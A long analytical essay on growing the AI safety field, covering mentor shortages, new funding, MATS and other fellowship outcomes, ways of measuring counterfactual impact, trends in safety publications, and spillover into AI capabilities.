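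Some roles are easier than others to fill from outside AI safety. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from the general labour market, and thought Iterators hired there could need six months or more to catch up. Amplifiers were much easier to hire, often with little background in AI safety. A manager from outside the field can't judge whether a research direction is promising, but can take over enough of a lead's other duties for the team to take on another junior researcher.

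Hobbhahn proposes easing the shortage of mentors by letting people mentor sooner. He argues in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that many fairly junior people would already be good at it, and that new organisations would give them somewhere to learn. These organisations wouldn't need a brilliant plan at first, since they could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work. He also thinks little would be lost if more than half of them failed, because most of their staff would otherwise not be working on AI safety and could take what they had learned elsewhere.

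That last argument works better for staff than for founders, because someone able to lead a new organisation might have been the supervisor an existing one was looking for. New organisations also need operations staff and a grantmaker's attention. Hobbhahn, who admits his bias as a founder, found operations less of an obstacle than he had feared, but Zurek's later evidence suggests that senior operations staff are now hard to hire. Hobbhahn's proposal is most convincing for people whose present employers don't let them supervise anyone, and weakest if inexperienced mentors would produce trainees who never learn to work alone.

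### What more money would change

Hobbhahn considered AI safety underfunded, and in 2024 small organisations were still generally short of money. By January 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting "a lot of available funding", especially for companies working on interpretability and security.

Much more charitable money may follow. Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had estimated the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion.

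It is unknown how much of this money will reach AI safety. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and donors may prefer global health, animal welfare or politics. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says it might grow a lot, but the increase KSL describes is a $1 billion commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health research and on dealing with consequences of AI such as job losses, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit gave away only $7.5 million in 2024.

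If 1% of the co-founders' $112 billion went to AI safety each year, it would pay for about 3,700 people at $300,000 each, the top of the range Hobbhahn suggested for staff at a new organisation. That is more than three times the field's 2025 headcount. Organisations could then employ every fellow who is ready to work alone, but they would have to compete for the same few supervisors, and salaries would rise much faster than the number of people able to lead a team.

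The field also needs grantmakers, and Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 grantmakers now give away $300 million, giving away another $1.1 billion at the same rate per person would take about 165 more. Small grantmaking teams can grow quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. But experienced grantmakers are often people who could also lead research or run an organisation. Foundations do hire some people straight from university, although critics say grantmakers in AI policy have too little experience of advocacy.

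Grantmakers could save time by making larger grants to organisations they already know. Those organisations would then need more managers, and the field's research would be less varied. Some organisations also couldn't accept the money. METR, for example, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, to stay impartial.

Money helps most when it pays for things the field can get quickly, such as jobs for people who are ready to work, research managers for overloaded leads, and salaries for experienced professionals while they learn the subject. It is less useful for producing research leads, and a surge in funding that stopped could leave trainees without jobs, as happened after the NIH's budget doubled. On the example's three-year schedule, juniors hired in spring 2027, when Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, would not become seniors until 2030.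 A donor who expects the decisive choices before then should look first for people who can already supervise or manage, including those who now work outside AI safety.

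## What became of the people recruited: surveys and alumni records

Field-builders can survey people in AI safety about what brought them there, or track where all of a programme's alumni went. Supporters cite both kinds of evidence, but neither directly measures the counterfactual share.

### What people say brought them in

In 2020 and 2023, Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In one open-ended question, the team asked them to name the four most important influences on their career.

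Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that in 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. Twelve percent named conferences run by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of AI safety. Only six people named MATS, but it was new, and the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

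Bergal acknowledges that the survey has biases. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and people who know a funder is asking may think of its grantees first. She says the team tries to correct for this when using the data.

The survey left out anyone who went to a university group and then took an unrelated job, and this gap is harder to correct for. The survey therefore shows how many people in the field credit a group, but a funder needs to know how many group members enter the field. The result would be the same whether the 82 respondents who named a group came from groups with 800 members in total or 8,000.

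Several influences can also each get full credit for the same career. Ryan Kidd listed seven influences for Bergal, including a university group, a book and a workshop that brought him from Australia to Berkeley. If missing any one of the first three would have kept him in physics, each can be credited with his whole career. A funder that adds up its grantees' claims would then count him several times.

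Two people could each truthfully list a programme among their top four influences even if the effects on them were very different. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street before he chose a year of safety internships. He credits a call with 80,000 Hours with changing how he thought about the decision. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but says a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner.

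### Where the alumni went

Alumni records should, in principle, leave no one out, because they start with everyone who took part. In a notice inviting applications, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded organisations that were still active. MATS didn't explain in the notice how it counted. It gave roughly the same percentages in a later notice, by which time it had supported 446 fellows.

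In a 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 of the roughly 157 alumni of its first four programmes (46%). Of those who replied, 78% (about 56 people) were doing alignment work and 1.4% were working on capabilities. The share of all alumni doing alignment work would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. The true share is probably below 78%, because people with good news are more likely to answer.

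Placement rates also depend on when alumni are surveyed and what counts as safety work. MATS followed up one group from its extension programme, which gives some scholars several more months of research. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work and 17% had not found employment. The placement rate is 83% if those doing some safety-related work are counted and 61% if they are not. Only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD. An employer trying to fill a post would greatly overestimate the supply of staff by relying on either placement rate.

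Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* has the widest coverage, with 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships in research, policy and journalism. About 80% of these alumni were still in AI safety. Clay presents this figure as a rough indication because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about what counts as safety work. He estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. He found 218 profiles for MATS, and one reader suggested that people who had left the field might no longer mention the programme, so the search could have missed them.

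Clay studied repeat fellowships more carefully. He found that 21.5% of the people in his sample had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done one afterwards. Among fellows at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% went on to another. Clay considered this inefficient, though Kidd compared it to undergraduates doing several internships. Repeat fellowships make successes harder to count, because two programmes can report the same person. They may also hide a shortage of jobs if some people take a second fellowship because nobody has hired them.

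BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports how many people already worked in the field when they started the course, which most programmes leave out. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. From the application forms, it estimated that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. It later checked each person's public profiles for signs of such work.

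This before-and-after comparison is better than a bare placement rate because it doesn't count those 18 people as results of the course. But applicants to a course on AI alignment are already interested in the subject, and the field was hiring quickly in the following years, so some of the students would have joined it without the course. The low cost still helps BlueDot's case. The course cost about £150,000, so even if it caused only ten people to join the field, the cost was £15,000 per person.

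### What an 80% placement rate can mean

Suppose a programme trains 100 fellows at $50,000 each, and 80 of them go on to work in AI safety. Suppose also that the work can matter for only five more years, and that the programme lets people who would have entered the field anyway start six months sooner.

| | Most would have joined anyway | Few would have joined anyway |
|---|---|---|
| In AI safety after the programme | 80 | 80 |
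| In AI safety without it | 70 | 20 |
| Additional people | 10 | 60 |
| Cost per additional person | $500,000 | $83,000 |
| Years of work added | 85 | 310 |

The programme's alumni page would look the same in both cases. The share of the 80 careers that would not have happened without the programme is 12.5% in one case and 75% in the other. The gap is narrower in years of work, but only because the people who would have joined anyway also gain half a year each.

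It is hard to tell which case better describes MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" can express a wide range of likelihoods. About a quarter said the programme brought their publication forward by at least a month, and 10% said by more than six months.

Kidd has argued that the usual alternative to MATS is bleak, with junior researchers applying for funding, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. This suggests that many fellows would have struggled without MATS, but also that they were determined to work in the field, in which case some would have entered it eventually.

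A placement rate can leave out some of a programme's effects. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research on a grant when he joined MATS, so he would probably have counted as placed with or without it. Yet he says Apollo Research wouldn't exist without the programme, because it gave him time to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues. If he is right, Apollo is MATS's largest single success, but it may add nothing to the programme's counterfactual placement rate.

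How a programme helps its alumni also affects what the field gains. Analyses attributed to MATS (2026), which are unsigned and not on the programme's own website, draw partly on a 2025 survey of 123 alumni. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. MATS cautions that the survey mainly attracted engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of the programme's impact aren't "a controlled estimate".

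New skills make alumni more productive in any job. A stronger CV may only move them ahead of equally good candidates, which helps them without adding to the field's work. References can add to it, because employers who can't judge candidates sometimes leave a post empty. But if the number of posts is fixed, as it nearly was for the Soviet mathematicians, even a programme that places all its fellows may leave the field no larger.

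### How unequal the results are, and who can predict them

So far, every career has counted equally. If a few people produce most of the value, whom a programme recruits matters more than how many it recruits.

MATS's publication records show large differences between fellows. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 12 of the 26 people in one group from the fifth cohort had no recorded publication. Among people from the sixth cohort, 31 of the 33 who stayed for the extension had published, compared with 26 of the 42 who didn't stay. The extra months may have helped, or the extension may have gone to people who would have published anyway. Publications are a poor measure of how much fellows differ in value, because they miss policy work, security work and research that companies keep private. But the share of fellows who become founders also suggests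 large differences, since one in ten has co-founded an organisation, and an organisation can employ many others.

Programmes find it hard to tell in advance who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how much of the variation in mentors' ratings could be predicted from fellows' applications. It found 8% in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. Even these figures may be too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows and the predictions were not checked on people outside the sample. The ratings are also crude. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, from research execution to knowledge of AI safety, but fellows who did well on one tended to do well on all, which suggests that mentors were mostly recording a general impression.

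However, the figures cover only people who got in, which makes application scores look less predictive than they are. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it is a much weaker predictor of who is best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Application scores could likewise separate strong applicants from weak ones and still fail to rank the 120 who got in.

The same problem weakens one of the analyses' main recommendations. In three cohorts, a coding test strongly predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated them, and MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. But fellows who got in with low coding scores probably had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding skill among those admitted. There is also a little evidence against the recommendation. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways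 add value?* reports that 14 applicants advanced through a special route based on the coding test, and mentors put about 36% of them on their ranked lists, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced in the usual way. That is only about five people, but it suggests that the main score misses some applicants whom mentors want.

To estimate how many good people a selective programme turns away, suppose 10,000 people apply and the 300 with the highest scores (3%) get in. Suppose also that scores and later performance both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5, so scores explain a quarter of the variation in performance. Only about 60 of the 300 applicants who would have done best get in. With a correlation of 0.7, about 100 would.

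Applicants just below the admissions cutoff would do nearly as well as those above it. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 people admitted would perform 1.13 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the next 300 would perform 0.85 above it. A programme with enough mentors could double its intake with only a modest fall in average quality. The fall would be larger in absolute terms if performance had a heavy tail, because small differences in ability would then correspond to larger differences in results.

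A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that a programme is turning away good people, because a famous programme attracts many unsuitable applicants. But MATS seems to have turned away good ones even when it was easier to get into. When it accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety research.

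The quality of MATS fellows doesn't seem to have fallen so far. In four successive cohorts, mentors gave fellows an average of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 and rated between a quarter and a third of them as high quality. But mentors may grade fellows against one another, which would keep the average steady even if their quality changed.

### Looking for researchers among consultants

Field-builders could look for people who have never applied, instead of choosing more carefully among those who do. *How much technical talent is there?*, which Coefficient Giving funded, searched for skilled machine-learning researchers at IT consultancies. It screened 2,121 organisations and found that 403 of them, with about 3.3 million employees in total, offered machine-learning services.

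To estimate how many of these employees could do technical research, the team began with 585 CVs from LinkedIn. Two people read each CV and decided whether its owner could, for example, train a language model from scratch and turn a research paper into working code. The readers judged that 153 could. The team then tested keyword searches and AI models on the same CVs and combined the six best methods, adjusting for their tendency to make the same errors. The combined method correctly identified 79% of the experts and misclassified about 7% of the others as experts. Applying this method to the 403 firms gave an estimate of 1,121 researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

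The middle figure is nearly twice the 600 people in the 2025 count of technical safety staff, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption about what share of employees are experts. When that share is tiny, an error rate of 7% is a serious problem. For the largest firms, the team assumed that about one employee in 1,000 was an expert, so a positive result raises the chance that a given person is one to only about 1%. In a firm with fewer than 100 staff, where the starting assumption was 10%, the same result raises it to 54%. As a check, the team ran the method on well-known AI companies and got a median of 9 researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. They attribute this low figure to starting assumptions meant for consultancies and to missing data, since no AI model had read the individual CVs.

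The team also tested what consultancies could do. They approached 97 companies, more than half outside the 403, and 20 applied. Eight completed a paid trial in July and August 2025, although two chose not to charge. Each had the equivalent of two people working for three days to build a method that makes an AI model unlearn information in stages, then add it to an existing codebase that tests whether the information is really gone. Two researchers scored the results, weighting correctness at 40% and experimental rigour at 25%.

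Three companies scored above 90% and were recommended for safety work. Two more were recommended conditionally, and three failed. Someone from METR helped run the same task with AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, eight times each, and every attempt scored between 30% and 40%. Most agents wrote plausible code and documentation, but few ran the unlearning to the end and none completed the final evaluation. Both models date from mid-2025, and AI agents have improved so much since then that the comparison is weak evidence about whether a consultancy would beat current ones.

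The trial shows that some firms outside the field have the technical ability for safety work. Eight self-selected companies can't show how common that ability is, and most of the companies approached never applied. Small firms said they lacked capacity, while large ones wanted bigger contracts.

The study hardly tested consultants' motivation. A consultant who works well on a contract may not want to change careers. This needn't matter for a well-defined task, because the client can check the result, but it matters more when someone has to notice that an experiment is designed to answer the wrong question. Even the strongest consultancies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to choose the direction and specify the results. Hiring consultancies could add a lot of research capacity without years of training, but it would require research leads, and the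 field already has too few.

### A comparison that would tell funders more

A researcher could find out what a fellowship adds by comparing applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. If the programme ranks applicants and admits the top 120, numbers 120 and 121 are probably very similar, apart from the fellowship. The researcher would follow both groups for two or three years and compare how many work in AI safety, in what jobs and with what results. Looking everyone up in public records would avoid relying on those who choose to answer a survey.

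Researchers could compare people who got a MATS place from the waiting list because somebody else declined with those next in line who didn't. About 63 people were on the list in summer 2026. MATS also has a sharp cut-off where it passes about 600 applicants on to mentors, but comparing people on either side of it wouldn't be much use. Mentors almost never choose applicants near the bottom of the 600, so people just above and just below the line both have almost no chance of a fellowship.

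One cohort would be too small to show whether admission to a programme affects who ends up in the field. If 80% of admitted applicants and 60% of the others ended up there, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even with places assigned by lottery. If the true figures were 80% and 70%, it would need about 290 in each group. Programmes would have to combine several years of records or share data with one another.

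A lottery among borderline applicants would give clearer results, because nobody could argue that the winners had been better to begin with. Kidd has discussed random admission as a hypothetical and asked what the upsides would be. One upside would be learning the programme's counterfactual effect. Little would be lost if mentors could barely distinguish the candidates, but more would be lost if a mentor had good reason to want one of them for a particular project.

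None of the alumni records described here includes such a comparison group. Clay calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg", says several fellowship leaders want a figure for it, and asks readers how to measure it.

Rejected applicants can also join another fellowship. If most of them did, comparing them with accepted applicants would show little effect from any one programme, even if fellowships as a whole had a large effect. The result would also apply only to applicants near the admission cutoff. That would help a funder decide whether to pay for 20 more places, but it would be weak evidence of how MATS affects its strongest applicants, who are the most likely to start another organisation like Apollo.

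## What a larger field has published: quality, direction and spillover into capabilities

Getting people into safety jobs helps only if they do useful work. Research papers are the easiest part of that work to count. Ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?*, a study mainly about how rarely safety research deals with racism.

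### How two studies counted the papers

*Whose Safety?* started from all 69,290 papers that the ten conferences accepted over six years. An AI model labeled each paper as safety, ethics, reliability, or other machine learning, based on its title and abstract. "Safety" covered only research on highly capable systems that people might misuse or lose control of, or that might pursue the wrong goals. A second pass rated how central this concern was to each paper and dropped those that raised it only in passing, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

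The number of safety papers rose 38-fold over the period, but the conferences also nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of accepted papers rose about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, used a much wider definition and found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the papers at the conferences they covered. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "harm" and "risk", and for narrower topics such as toxic language and misinformation, which produced too many matches to check by hand. Their count was about 600 in 2022, so it slightly more than tripled in three years. The narrower count rose more than tenfold over the same years, since *Whose Safety?* found only 126 papers in 2021 and 2022 combined.

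Whether a paper counts as safety research depends heavily on who defines the term. *Whose Safety?* used its own model to classify 1,882 papers that an earlier study, *Mind the Gap!*, had classed as safety, and the model labeled only 27% of them as safety.

Neither study measures quality. A title and abstract can't reveal a badly designed experiment, and neither team tried to judge whether the results were right. In *Whose Safety?*, a second AI model agreed with the first for 98% of papers on whether to keep or drop them, but this shows only that the labels are fairly consistent.

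The counts are also a poor measure of what field-building has achieved. The number of safety papers rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while the technical workforce in the staff lists only doubled between 2022 and 2025. Much of the growth probably came from academics outside those lists, many of whom began to study language models when other researchers did. *Whose Safety?* also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where safety organisations often publish their work.

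### Whether standards have fallen

Many safety researchers avoid peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that publishes much of its work as preprints or on LessWrong, where the comments come largely from people who already share its outlook. One reason is that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Another is that peer review in computer science is often bad, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, also asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to was already a colleague.

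AI companies review their researchers' papers, but not always for accuracy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for anything that might look bad, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

An ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues gives a similar picture of the field. According to the summary in *Whose Safety?*, safety researchers form a lively but insular community that developed mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary, its own reading list and overlapping funders.

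These accounts don't compare today's standards with those from when the field was smaller. If anything, the field seems to have been more isolated then. Krueger says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, whereas it is now a popular subject in computer science departments. Far more safety papers also go through peer review than in 2020, though some of the reviews are poor.

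In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a stricter code for the field, because a safety claim has to rule out rare disasters, which a good average score can't do. One of the code's eight principles is independent verification. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim.

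The sample has only ten papers, so the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also unfair to new papers, because others usually can't replicate a result until it is out. Looking for replications published afterwards would be more informative. Navaie plans a larger sample with a second coder, but the plan doesn't compare older papers with newer ones.

So standards are probably uneven, but none of this shows that they fell as the field grew. The lack of independent checks might be a reason to recruit, because replicating published work is a well-defined task that suits junior researchers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo suggested replication as a first project for new organisations.

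### Whether later stages can filter people out

In 2023, MATS replied to critics who thought training programmes were growing the field too fast. They worried, among other things, that newcomers would bring naive views or defer too much to their mentors. MATS answered that it selected carefully. Applicants had to know as much about AI safety as someone who had finished an introductory course, and they had to answer hard questions about the subject. A month into the in-person programme, each scholar had to submit a plan that named a threat and explained how the project would reduce it.

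Ryan Kidd went further in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post he describes as mostly "hot takes" from someone with a conflict of interest. He wrote that he doesn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argued that funders and selective programmes can reject any weak candidates outreach attracts, that forums can hide poor posts, and that funders can slow the field's growth as a last resort. He also wrote that growth needn't lower the average, because most smart people don't work on AI safety, and that he would expect more impact overall even if it did. That last point agrees with the dilution test, under which a lower average does harm only if newcomers reduce what others produce.

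Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied, "No, you can't." He argued that the people a field attracts and then rejects will feel owed something. They learn to look like good candidates, so applications and references become less informative. At worst, they organise and try to weaken the field's judgement so they can get in. Habryka compared this to elite universities, where he thinks a wider intake has led to pressure for easier admission and higher grades.

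An invented example shows what each argument depends on. Suppose 200 suitable and 800 unsuitable people apply to a programme, which accepts 80% of the suitable applicants and 5% of the unsuitable ones. It admits 160 suitable and 40 unsuitable people, so 80% of its intake is suitable. Outreach then raises the applicant pool to 400 suitable and 4,800 unsuitable people.

| | Suitable people accepted | Unsuitable people accepted | Suitable share |
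|---|---|---|---|
| Before outreach | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After outreach, same filter | 320 | 240 | 57% |
| After outreach, applicants learn to pass | 320 | 480 | 40% |
| After outreach, stricter filter | 320 | 80 | 80% |

Kidd's argument holds if the programme can run the stricter filter, which has to reject more than 98% of unsuitable applicants without losing any more of the suitable ones, and which takes up experienced people's time. Habryka's argument holds if applicants learn faster than the programme improves its tests. Even then, the programme finds twice as many suitable people as before, so the outcome depends on how much harm the other 480 do.

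Kidd cites MATS's acceptance rate, which fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and says he hasn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants. The lack of pressure is some evidence against Habryka so far, but the falling acceptance rate isn't because, as Habryka pointed out, it would also fall if more people were trying to game the process.

Habryka and Kidd also disagreed about the quality of MATS participants. Habryka thought it very obvious that the median participant had become worse, and claimed that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called this incorrect and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved, though mentors' average ratings barely changed across the four cohorts with published figures. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts commented on *AI safety undervalues founders*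 that quality had probably gone down slightly. The commenter said the fourth cohort had more very impressive people and more very weak ones. In the eighth, they said, a few people seemed never to have thought about the risk of extinction, though most were very concerned about it.

The two men were partly measuring different things. Kidd accepted that mentors increasingly want people who can run experiments and care less about whether they know the strategic arguments, which he considers a good thing. MATS had tried strategy workshops, but few people took much part. MATS therefore seems to have maintained or raised its technical standard, while its scholars may understand less about why the work matters. Kidd's later stages can only enforce the standards that mentors and funders choose to test.

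The change may also have a simpler cause. Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, most of whom had already taken part by the time MATS expanded. If so, changing how applicants are selected would not solve the problem.

In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, Habryka proposes turning unsuitable people away before they have invested much. He thinks a community's fiercest enemies are often former members who felt betrayed after making it their home. Turning people away early is kind to those who really are unsuitable, but someone has to recognise them in time.

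One reader doubted that this is possible, and Habryka replied that it is usually quite obvious who won't work out. Someone guessed in reply that, among forum members who don't post obvious rubbish, about 20 are a good fit for every one who isn't, and that early warning signs shift those odds by a factor of three at most. A moderator who acted on those signs would then remove about seven good members for each bad one. For fellowships, these doubts look better founded than Habryka's confidence, since applications to MATS only weakly predicted mentors' ratings.

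Another commenter on Kidd's post raised a problem that even a perfect filter wouldn't solve. Newcomers need time to pick up a field's knowledge and habits from the people already there. If a field grows by 30% a year and 5% of its members leave each year, nearly half of its members joined within the last two years. With 10% growth and the same departure rate, only a quarter did. A fast-growing field could therefore lose hard-won lessons.

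### Whether newcomers fill gaps

From 2020 to 2025, 72% of the safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of 2,182 papers were mainly about control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. The mix also changed as the field grew. The paper counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

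| Type of research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 19 papers (56%) | 417 papers (33%) |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 6 papers (18%) | 770 papers (60%) |
| Agent foundations (theory of how goal-directed systems behave) | 6 papers (18%) | 8 papers (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 3 papers (9%) | 90 papers (7%) |

Agent foundations' share of the field fell because the field grew while its own output stayed at a handful of papers a year. Almost all the extra researchers therefore went into other areas.

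This isn't enough to show crowding. Few people used chatbots in 2020, and once millions did, the field needed more research on how to attack and protect chatbots. The figure of 28 papers also understates the work on neglected topics. The study gives each paper only one main topic, so one that uses interpretability to detect deception may count only as interpretability. The study also leaves out reports in which safety organisations and companies publish tests for dangerous capabilities.

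The evidence of crowding is more direct in interpretability. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream conferences. This is ordinary duplication, and reading more widely would prevent some of it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that the demand for supervision was itself drawing academics into the field, because students need advisors and funders need people to give grants to.

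A more radical complaint is that most of the field avoids its central problem, which is aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). One critic, commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, wrote that recruits tend to avoid the real problem and work on something easier but ultimately useless. The critic accused MATS of getting rid of nearly all the mentors who worked on what mattered. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, and that a committee including experts in their field had advised on the decision. The critic then called MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered and said their real disagreement was with most of the field. Habryka similarly doubts that progress on safety would look any different if nobody had done the kinds of applied work that expand easily.

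The main objection is that researchers may not have to align superintelligence themselves. Another commenter argued that ordinary safety work can make the next generations of AI honest enough to help with research on later ones, and gives people more chances to catch a system that is working against them. A thousand papers about present models could then be worth writing, though the critic would consider them nearly worthless if methods that work on today's models fail on much more capable ones. They disagree about how future AI will behave, which counting papers can't settle.

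A funder who is unsure could still pay for both. If agent foundations produces eight papers a year and red-teaming produces hundreds, the next good theorist is less likely than the next red-teamer to repeat someone else's work. But new people won't spread out by themselves, because they need mentors and jobs, which are mostly in areas that are already large. Another commenter under Kidd's post feared that his advice to founders would produce a fifth company for testing models and a fourth interpretability lab, when the best reason to start an organisation is that nobody else is working on a problem.

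Critics also tend to find gaps where their own interests lie. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 were on how AI affects people's thinking and mental health. *Whose Safety?* found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups and that none of them names Black communities, though this is partly because its definition puts most research on social bias under ethics. These gaps are real, but they don't show that filling them would be the best use of the next researcher.

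### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Few MATS alumni seem to go into capabilities research. One person (1.4%) in the programme's 2024 survey had done so, though alumni who had left safety may have been less likely to reply. Some safety jobs also help AI companies build better products.

MATS argued in 2023 that the risk of spillover into capabilities was small because most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, and only 10% were undergraduates. It also paid much less than an industry internship, to put off people who mainly wanted an AI career. It estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, since there was more easy work left in safety and many capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation.

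The weakness of this estimate is that it uses a "typical" researcher as the comparison. A MATS graduate who switches to capabilities is unlikely to end up making image generators. MATS selects for the skills that leading AI companies want, so the fair comparison is with researchers at those companies.

A related argument is that a programme that adds one person to safety and one to capabilities still helps if safety depends on the relative size of the two groups. One more person adds 0.09% to a safety field of 1,100 but only 0.01% to a capabilities workforce of 10,000. Kidd takes roughly this view. He worries about safety falling behind, and says that leading AI companies were growing two- to threefold a year while the number of researchers MATS placed grew by only 25%.

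But the absolute speed of AI progress matters too, because faster progress leaves less time for research that has to happen in sequence and for governments to act. If a programme sends eight people into safety for every one it sends into capabilities, and the critical period is four years away, the eight safety recruits add 32 years of work before then. If progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, adding one to 10,000 brings the critical period forward by about three and a half hours, so 1,100 safety researchers together lose 0.44 years of work. The capabilities recruit would need about 70 times the average influence to cancel out the work the safety recruits add.

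An ordinary job change therefore does little damage. But a few people do have that much influence, and they matter more than the average. If someone founds a company that brings the critical period forward by a year, the field loses 1,100 person-years of research, as much as 275 recruits would do in four years.

Recruiters can't easily tell who those people will be, even though they can have a lot of influence over careers. In a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2018 to 2020 described their clearest effect on a participant. The participant had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it, then a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm.

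New companies are another route for spillover into capabilities. Habryka expects that many young people who are encouraged to found a safety organisation will end up selling AI companies practice tasks for training models. A task meant to make a model more honest may instead make it more capable. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, so more would follow. Counting organisations also gives a company that speeds up the whole industry the same weight as a small nonprofit.

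The largest possible spillover into capabilities, the founding of major AI companies, has already happened. When Kidd praised AI safety's founders, Habryka asked whether the main examples weren't the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Kidd's own examples were the founders of organisations such as Redwood, METR and Apollo. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also says that writings about the danger of AI inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

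Nobody knows how much later today's AI would have arrived without those early warnings. OpenAI's first GPT model built on the transformer, which Google had introduced the year before, so others might have built something similar soon afterwards. One commenter argued that people can't solve a problem they have never heard of, and that some early attempts to help were bound to go wrong. That is a fair defence of publicising the risk, but a weaker one of any particular programme, because researchers could have warned people without encouraging them to start AI companies. Supporters who credit early writings and workshops with creating the safety field should also count the companies that work inspired.

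This history is only a rough guide to what fellowships do now. Few fellows could found a company like OpenAI today because, according to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Fellows are much more likely to join an existing AI company, where one more researcher usually changes little, or to start a small company that sells to the existing ones.

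## Experiments that add AI agents instead of people

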